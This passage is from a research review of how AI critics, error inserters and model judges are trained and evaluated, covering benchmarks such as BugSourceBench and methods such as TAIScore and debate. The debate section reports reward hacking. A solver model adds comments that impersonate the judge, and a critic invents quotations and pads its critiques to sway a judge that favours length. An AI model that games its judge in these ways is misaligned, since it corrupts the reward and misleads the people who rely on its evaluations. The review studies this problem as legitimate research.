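Poor imitation of natural errors doesn't explain the drop. The team took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model, started the inserter at the point in the solution where each one occurred, and had it generate 10,000 errors. At least 95% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit.

The team also considered whether the models failed because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They had added Sudoku for this reason: anyone can check a move against the rules. Accuracy improved more in Sudoku for two of the models, but the models still missed most of the natural errors.

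They conclude that natural errors depend on context. A model makes particular mistakes in particular places, and covering the same types of error overall is not enough. They argue that this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts, has worked better for teaching self-correction.

The imitation test supports this reading, because it compared errors only at points where the model had already gone wrong. During training, the inserter chose steps at random, so if a model gets 5% of its steps wrong, about 95% of inserted errors will fall on steps it would have got right. The model can catch those errors by redoing the step and comparing the results. If it redoes a step that contains a natural error, it is likely to get the same wrong result and miss the error.

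This account is speculative, but it fits another finding. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases, sometimes right after writing that it had made one. However, the team also tried more elaborate ways of choosing where to insert errors, and these didn't help, which counts against the account. The team doesn't describe these methods, so it's unclear whether any of them targeted the steps that were hard for the model.

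The same problem could affect a critic that starts from the same model that wrote the answer, as the critics in CTRL did. A critic that would also have misread the request for the averaging function is unlikely to flag the resulting code. If another model wrote the answer, the two models may share fewer weaknesses. This may partly explain why SPC's critic improved on natural errors after training against an inserter, although it had also learned from steps that people had marked.

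Other parts of the experiment are less relevant to critics. The models had to notice an error in the very next line, while a critic can read the whole answer first. They got credit for noticing just by producing a stock phrase, which is closer to discrimination than to critique. The models were also tiny and had only supervised training. The low correction rates matter less than the low detection rates, since a critique can be useful even if the critic can't supply the right answer.

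The team also prompted language models to insert more realistic errors, but the output often included text saying that a mistake was being made, or contained mistakes that looked implausible. SCRIT's inserted bugs had a similar weakness.

### BugSourceBench: the same tasks with different bugs

It is hard to compare the difficulty of different kinds of bugs when each kind comes from different programs. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, addressed this with BugSourceBench, a benchmark in which each programming task has several faulty programs from different sources but the same instructions and tests. The main test set has 127 tasks and four sources.

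- **Human.** Two annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution so that it failed at least one test.
- **Human-edited.** OpenAI's gpt-5-mini tried to solve the task and failed, and annotators then changed its program further while keeping it wrong.
- **Qwen errors.** Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and failed.
- **gpt-oss errors.** A stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, tried to solve the task and failed.

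The first group consists of inserted errors, although the paper describes them as human-written bugs and a realistic source. The instructions encouraged realistic slips, such as a wrong constant or a missing case, but the annotators broke correct code on purpose, much as OpenAI's contractors did. Only the last two groups consist of natural errors, and both come from models, so the benchmark contains no mistakes that a programmer made by accident.

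The table gives the percentage of programs that GPT-5.2 repaired, with and without the output of the failed tests.

| Source of the bug | Without test output | With test output |
|---|---|---|
| Human (inserted) | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Human-edited | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen errors | 19.7 | 44.9 |
| gpt-oss errors | 17.3 | 50.4 |

Without test output, GPT-5.2 repaired 86 of the 127 inserted bugs but only 25 and 22 of the natural ones. The gap was wider for a Claude Sonnet model, which repaired 76.4% of the inserted bugs but 15.7% and 13.4% of the natural ones.

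The inserted bugs were easier even though they did at least as much damage. Code containing them failed 66% of the tests on average, compared with 65% for the Qwen errors and 54% for the gpt-oss errors.

A better explanation is that an inserted bug leaves most of a correct program intact. When GPT-5.2 wrote solutions to the same tasks from scratch, 46.5% passed. Starting from a program with an inserted bug raised its success rate by 21 points, presumably because it could work out how to solve the task from the rest of the program. Starting from a natural failure lowered the rate by 27 to 29 points, so GPT-5.2 would have done better to ignore the faulty program and start again. The published repair prompt discourages starting again, because it includes an instruction to keep the solution reasonably close to the given one.

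Providing the test output made no difference for inserted bugs but added 25 and 33 points for natural errors, which supports this explanation. Many natural errors may come from misunderstanding what the task requires, which a failed test can clear up. In one task, a function has to add up the rows of a table and analyse the totals. To insert a bug, the annotator changed a setting in the analysis, whereas Qwen and gpt-oss both added up the numbers in the wrong direction.

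The benchmark therefore shows that the inserted bugs were much easier to repair, but not that they were equally easy to find. A fixer can succeed by rewriting the whole program without locating the fault, and a critic can locate a fault it couldn't repair. Still, correct surrounding code should help a critic too, as the leftover list of positive numbers does in the averaging function.

To test whether the bugs look alike, Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort them by type, and found that the mix varied by source. For example, the gpt-oss bugs were more often missed special cases and constraints, while the Qwen bugs were more often wrong data types and misused libraries.

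They then applied an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, to the differences between each faulty program and the correct solution. The results clustered by source, but some of the clustering may reflect the size of the change rather than the kind of mistake. An inserted bug differs from the correct solution by a few small edits, while the differences for a natural error can cover the whole program because the model wrote its solution independently.

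### How self-play drifts away from real errors

Choi and colleagues used the benchmark to study self-play between an error inserter and a fixer. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, plays both roles:

1. The inserter reads a task and a correct solution and writes four broken versions.
2. The tests reject any version that doesn't run or still passes everything.
3. The fixer makes four attempts to repair each remaining bug, with the test output in view.
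4. The fixer earns 1 for each repair that passes all the tests. The inserter earns 1 for a bug that the fixer repairs in one to three of its four attempts. It loses 0.2 if the fixer always or never succeeds, and 1 if the bug was invalid.

As in SPC, the validity check stops the inserter from earning reward with harmless edits. But the reward doesn't favour bugs that a person or a model might really produce. As training continued, the inserter's bugs became harder and the fixer got better at repairing them. On BugSourceBench, however, the fixer improved at first and then got worse, most of all on the two groups that annotators had worked on. Choi and colleagues call this distribution drift.

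Their remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses a reference set of 900 bugs in equal numbers from the four sources, all from training tasks. The fixer sometimes practises on a reference bug instead of a newly inserted one. The inserter also earns a bonus for resembling the reference set, so its reward for a valid bug b becomes

$$r(b) = r_{\text{base}}(b) + \lambda\left(\text{sim}(b) - B\right)$$

where r_base is the reward from the fourth step, sim(b) is the bug's similarity to its five nearest reference bugs on a scale from 0 to 1, and B is a running average of recent similarities. The weight λ is 0.2, and the bonus also has upper and lower limits.

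A bonus this small can't make an easy bug worth more than one of suitable difficulty. It can still determine what the inserter learns, because GRPO compares each bug only with the other three for the same task. If all four earn a base reward of 1, their total rewards differ only by the similarity bonus, and GRPO rescales even small differences to the same scale as large ones.

The similarity score uses the same embedding of code differences as the clustering test, so it may partly reward larger changes. In the one published comparison, the inserter made a single simple error before anchored training and several at once afterwards, including a wrong return value and poor error handling.

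The table gives the percentage of programs that the fixer repaired on its first attempt, with test output.

| Training | Human (inserted) | Human-edited | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Frozen inserter, plus reference bugs | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Self-play with a fixed menu of edits | 59.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
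| Self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The third row is the clearest case of training on inserted errors failing to transfer. When the inserter was limited to mutation-style edits, the fixer improved slightly on inserted bugs and got worse on every other kind. Its success rate on natural errors fell by about half, but only from about nine repaired programs to four or five. The row's average is calculated from its other figures.

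Ordinary self-play did better, and most of its gain on natural errors came from the gpt-oss group. The anchored version repaired about 27 programs in each natural group, up from about nine before training.

But the anchored version had trained on natural errors from the same two models that supplied the test, so its gains don't show that inserted errors alone can teach a model to repair natural ones. The frozen-inserter version had the same reference bugs and gained much less, so natural errors weren't sufficient by themselves either. Adding only the reference bugs to self-play raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, adding only the similarity bonus raised it to 30.9%, and adding both raised it to 36.1%. As with Break-It-Fix-It in 2021, a learned inserter worked best when it had natural errors to imitate.

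### Conflicting figures for the human bugs

According to the paper's abstract, self-play made the fixer worse on human-authored bugs, but in the main results its success rate on them rose from 58.3% to 63.7%. The text also gives 30.8% and 30.7% as the results on human-authored bugs for the untrained model and the one trained with a frozen inserter, but those are the figures for human-edited bugs. The tables list 58.3% for both models on human-authored bugs.

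Another experiment in the same paper does show a large decline. It compares models that share weights between the two roles with models that don't, and ordinary self-play with shared weights repairs only 31.7% of the human bugs. Choi and colleagues don't explain why this differs from their main results. They picked checkpoints with a validation set, so the main results may come from before the decline in their training curves. With another base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, self-play lowered the result on human bugs only from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one program.

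The evidence for drift is therefore less consistent than the abstract implies. Ordinary self-play averaged 29.1% in the main results and 20.9% in the weight-sharing experiment, a gap larger than the 7-point advantage the paper reports for anchoring. The anchored version varied much less, at 36.1% and 35.5%, and was ahead in both experiments.

Another table compares sets of reference bugs, but two of its printed averages appear to be swapped. Going by the scores for the four groups, a reference set of only natural model errors averaged 34.5% and one of only human bugs averaged 32.0%, so the natural errors were the better reference overall. The human-only set did better on human bugs (67.5% compared with 65.4%) but worse on gpt-oss errors (11.0% compared with 17.3%).

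### Evidence from detectors and critics

Repair results are only indirect evidence about critique. The closest equivalents to critique models are bug detectors, which flag faulty code without explaining it. *DeepMutants* (2021) reports that detectors do best on the kind of inserted bug they trained on. Training on stronger inserted bugs, designed to fit their context, improved performance on real bugs by 5.8% compared with training on weaker ones. Performance on the stronger bugs also predicted performance on real bugs better than performance on the weaker ones did.

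*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes a much larger gap. Detectors trained on inserted bugs were often over 90% accurate on test sets of inserted bugs, but on real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between inserted and real bugs.

The rarity of bugs in real projects alone could produce a gap of this size, even if the bugs were identical to those in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of sound functions. On a test set that is half buggy, its accuracy is 90%. In a project of 10,000 functions where one in 100 has a bug, it would correctly flag 90 functions and wrongly flag 990, so only 8% of its warnings would be right. A critic trained mainly on broken answers runs the same risk of giving mostly false warnings when errors are rare, however realistic its training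 errors are.

The remedy in the 2022 paper was to train the detector first on inserted bugs, so that it learned the task, and then on real ones. These detectors worked well on real software for the three types of bug the team studied. Like Anchored Self-Play, this method uses inserted errors to supplement natural ones rather than replace them.

Results conflict for critics that write explanations. CriticGPT and SPC improved on natural errors after training that relied heavily on inserted ones, while SCRIT's critic got worse. The projects differ in who inserted the errors, how the critic was trained and what was measured, so comparing them can't show how much the source of the errors matters. A fair test would train two copies of the same critic, one on inserted errors and the other on an equal number of natural errors from the same tasks, then test both copies on both kinds of error.

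BugSourceBench could supply part of the material, since its larger test set has 517 tasks with a faulty program from each source, but it lacks a written description of each natural error. Whoever runs the experiment would have to pay experts to find and describe those errors, and avoiding that expense was what first made inserted errors attractive.

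## Critics for tasks without tests or answer keys, 2026

An essay, a plan or a research idea has no definite standard of correctness, unlike a proof, which is either valid or invalid even if only an expert can tell. Nobody can write a test suite for a persuasive letter, so a correction reward like CTRL's has no tests to run on the revision. Instead, developers usually use a model judge, a language model that scores the text, and its scores determine which critiques the critic learns to write.

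### Why the judge has to see the whole exchange

Suppose someone asks for a one-page letter urging a town council to build a cycle lane, and the first draft never mentions the cost. A critic writes three critiques, and the reviser acts on each one separately.

- Critique D points out that the cost is missing and asks for a sentence about it. The reviser adds one.
- Critique E asks for a new letter built around costs and injury rates in comparable towns. The reviser has no such figures and changes only the opening.
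- Critique F asks for a more engaging letter. The reviser livens up the tone and happens to add a sentence about the cost.

| Critique | Critique judged alone | Revised letter judged alone | Everything judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (missing cost) | Good | Better than the draft | High |
| E (comparable towns) | Very good | No better | Low |
| F (more engaging) | Poor | Better than the draft | Low |

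Rewarding good critiques favours E, which didn't help. Rewarding good letters gives F the same reward as D, even though F never mentioned the problem that the reviser fixed.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found real cases like Critique E. In one, the task was to write a birthday poem of 12 to 16 lines, and a judge rated a 32-billion-parameter model's critique above an 8-billion-parameter model's. The smaller model proposed local changes, such as replacing stock metaphors, and the reviser made them. The larger model proposed a redesign in 12 to 14 lines with a progression through the seasons, but the reviser wrote 17 lines and left out the progression.

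The team picked that case to illustrate the problem, but the averages over 1,000 requests show the same pattern. With an 8-billion-parameter reviser, switching to the larger critic raised the rating of the critiques by 0.13 on a 10-point scale but lowered the rating for how well the reviser followed them by 0.22. The improvement in the revised texts still grew by 0.09. Keeping the critique and switching to a larger reviser increased the improvement by 0.31.

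### TAIScore and the alternating updates

To reward only critiques like D, Kim and colleagues had the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, read the request, draft, critique and revision together. It rates four things from 1 to 10: the quality of the critique, how far the reviser followed it, how much the draft improved on the point the critique raised, and whether the critique and revision still fit the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), which is used as the critic's reward.

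No formula ties the overall score to the four ratings. The prompt reserves high scores for critiques that identify an important, fixable problem and lead to an improvement, but nothing enforces this. DeepSeek's rule for its proof critic was stricter, since an invented flaw could cancel the whole reward. The TAIScore judge also has to infer whether the critique caused the improvement, because it isn't given what the reviser would have written without one.

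The critic and the reviser both start as Qwen3-8B and take turns to train:

1. The reviser drafts a response to each of 2,000 requests. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, the reviser rewrites the draft four times, and the judge scores each attempt. GRPO then updates the critic.
2. The updated critic reviews drafts for another set of requests, and the reviser rewrites them. The judge compares each revision with its draft, this time without seeing the critique. The team takes 2,000 pairs in which the revision won and uses DPO to make the reviser favour the better version.
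3. The critic then trains on drafts by the improved reviser, and the cycle repeats until each model has had three updates.

The second step trains the reviser to write first drafts that resemble its revisions, so it then needs less criticism. The critic has to adapt, because the reviser may no longer need advice that used to help it and may now be able to use advice that was once too difficult.

### Results, and who judged them

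The table shows scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. Qwen3-8B's first drafts scored 72.3. The middle column gives the scores after the original reviser acted on each kind of critique. The last column gives the scores for the first drafts it wrote after training on the resulting pairs.

| Source of the critiques | Revised drafts | First drafts after training |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a second pass | 73.3 | – |
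| TAIScore critic, but critiques of other texts | 72.9 | – |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| Critic rewarded for good critiques | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| TAIScore with alternating updates | – | 76.7 |

The first two rows are controls. A second pass without a critique produced about a third of the improvement, and critiques written for other texts gave worse results than no critique. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the critiques.

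The evidence that TAIScore is the better reward is weaker. TAIScore led the reward for better revisions by 0.7 points before the reviser was trained and by 0.3 afterwards. The published uncertainty is about 0.1, but it covers only repeated outputs from the same trained models, so a second training run could easily change the 0.3-point gap.

A model also scored the responses on WritingBench and the team's two other benchmarks. As a human check, three university students compared responses to 50 WritingBench requests without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAIScore-trained writer on 42 requests and the original writer on 3. They also preferred the TAIScore-trained writer to the one trained on gpt-oss-120B's critiques, by 35 to 7, and alternating updates to a single stage, by 36 to 5.

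The students didn't compare TAIScore with the reward for better revisions, which is the comparison that would test the method's main claim. They also read only the final texts, so no person checked whether the weaknesses the critic named were real.

Tailoring the critic to a reviser has drawbacks. Critics trained with two smaller revisers brought Qwen3-8B's drafts only to 74.6 and 75.1, below the 75.4 it reached with the untrained gpt-oss-120B as critic. The critic also gets little reward for naming a serious flaw that an 8-billion-parameter model can't fix, though a person may need to hear about that flaw most.

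### Debate: a critic against the judge's mistakes

The students' votes can't show whether the judge's scores became less reliable during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this by using mathematics problems with known answers and keeping those answers out of the reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.)

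In the baseline, a model called Alice writes a solution, and the judge, a weaker model from the same Gemini family, reads it and votes eight times on whether the answer is right. Alice's reward r is the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic called Bob writes a critique of the solution, and the judge reads both before voting. The critique can be up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Bob's reward is 1 - r. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and both roles train together while the judge stays fixed.

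Bob therefore gains only when Alice loses, whether or not Alice is right. If a correct solution would win all eight votes, confirming it earns Bob nothing, while a misleading objection that turns two votes against it earns 0.25. In most runs, the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of solutions, and in nearly all of them by 60%. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

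The stability matters more than the two points because someone training a model to write essays has no accuracy curve and so can't stop training at its peak.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison can't show how long a baseline trained more slowly would have stayed stable.

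Many of Bob's objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every round, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues now expect a critic to exploit its judge unless something restrains it.

With a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and a 50-word limit on its answers, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. A critic can evidently make a solver's training more robust even when its critiques are unreliable.

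### Convincing the judge of the truth

Two side experiments used the true answers to train Bob on solutions from a fixed version of Alice. In the first, Bob earned reward for criticizing wrong solutions or supporting right ones, and learned to tell them apart reasonably well. In the second, Bob earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading Bob's argument, and progress was slow.

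The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the team published only curves. Still, the contrast suggests that Bob's ability to recognize errors wasn't the main obstacle. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely. Either problem would also affect a critic of essays, but nobody could detect it there.

### Ideas that an experiment can test later

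The only way to settle whether an idea will improve a machine-learning program is to run the experiment, which takes resources. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change will raise the program's score, lower it or leave it the same. To make the prediction, the critic reads descriptions of the current program and the change, and compares them on a list of criteria for the task.

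The team collected about 28,000 proposals and ran them all. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote critiques for supervised training, and the team kept those that predicted the outcome correctly. For the hardest 24% of examples, Gemini failed to predict the outcome even after a hint, so the team revealed the outcome and asked it for reasoning to match. The team then used reinforcement learning on a separate set, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and -1 for a wrong one.

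As with verdict rewards for proofs, a prediction that is correct by luck earns full reward even if the reason given for it is bad. The list of criteria seems to have reduced the harm from this. When critics could reason freely, reinforcement learning lowered their accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%, and their analyses became shorter and more superficial. With the list, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.7%.

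These figures are for a critic with 9 billion parameters. A critic with 35 billion scored 63.3%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 46.6%. The comparison is biased against Gemini because about two thirds of the test examples are ones it had already failed eight times.

The test is also easier than it looks. If T is the share of all examples that a model correctly predicts to be improvements and A is its accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether a change helps, then

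$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + 1 - A}$$

Another model in the comparison had an accuracy (A) of 0.584 and an F1 of 0.736, which means that true positives made up 58% of the proposals (T = 0.58). At least 58% of the proposals were therefore improvements, so a critic that always predicted an improvement would be at least 58% accurate. The trained critics beat that accuracy by at most about 3 and 5 points.

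The results with a working agent are more convincing. The agent proposed 16 changes at a time and ran only the one the critic chose. On 20 tasks that the critics hadn't been trained on, the agent's average score was 30.4 without a critic, 32.5 with the untrained 9-billion-parameter model as critic and 34.2 with the trained one. The untrained critic therefore accounted for more than half of the gain.

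Bai and colleagues also used the critic as a reward model to train another model to propose ideas. The critic judged each idea 16 times. If at most three judgements disagreed with the majority, the majority verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the team ran the experiment. They ran experiments for 36% of ideas, which allowed 2.75 times as many training steps for the same number of experiments. On the test set, a similar rule caught about 70% of the critic's mistakes and missed the rest because the critic was confident in those verdicts.

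An experiment is also an incomplete check on an idea. A change that lets test data leak into training could raise the measured score, and the critic would be rewarded for approving it.

Predicting the results of experiments remains difficult for models in general. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested five leading models and found that they were better at predicting whether a change would help than at picking the changes with large effects. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711 by letting an untrained model choose which ideas to run. The score reached 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

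### Do the critic and the judge share blind spots?

A model judge is often the only practical source of reward for written work, and it doesn't have to be perfect. GRPO compares critiques of the same draft, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all of them does no harm.

The harm comes from mistakes that favour some critiques over others, especially if every available check repeats them. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a second judge from another company, rescore 800 revisions. The two judges' top choices overlapped for 89.5% of requests, and they agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie.

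Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation. Ten such judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and two are worth about 1.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that a panel drawn from seven model families did no better in any meaningful way than its best member.

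Shared errors are a particular problem when the judge and the model under review are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves and overrate models from their own family most. Shared false beliefs cause a similar problem in self-play. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* offers some counterevidence, since its models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

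The check with Claude also can't show whether the trained critic had learned to exploit the judge, because the critiques came from Qwen3-8B, apparently before any critic training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a better test, which scores outputs throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger one. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant bias in either judge can't produce that pattern, but the test would miss a blind spot that both judges share.

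### Inserted errors as a test

None of the three teams tested its critic by inserting errors, for example by removing the cost from a good letter. Other researchers have used such tests on models that review research.

For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues had models insert one methodological flaw into each of 1,858 descriptions of published experiments. People with graduate training in the field reviewed a sample, from which the team estimated that 86% of the items were valid. Given both versions of a description, Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder one in both presentation orders 77.9% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. When it scored each version separately, as a critic normally would, it rated the original higher only 68.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

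Models that chose the flawed version had often identified the problem but excused it because the proposal disclosed it or because it followed common practice. A judge that excused flaws for these reasons would also reward a critic for doing so.

Systems that review whole papers have had more trouble finding inserted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026), built on a model with 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors in 115 papers, the best result in its comparison. It recorded some of the missed errors in its working notes but left them out of the review.

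Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model insert contradictions into conference papers. People who read 50 of these contradictions found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so different reviewers miss partly different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The missing cost in the letter to the council is the same kind of flaw, and a judge that overlooks it can't mark down a critic that also overlooks it.
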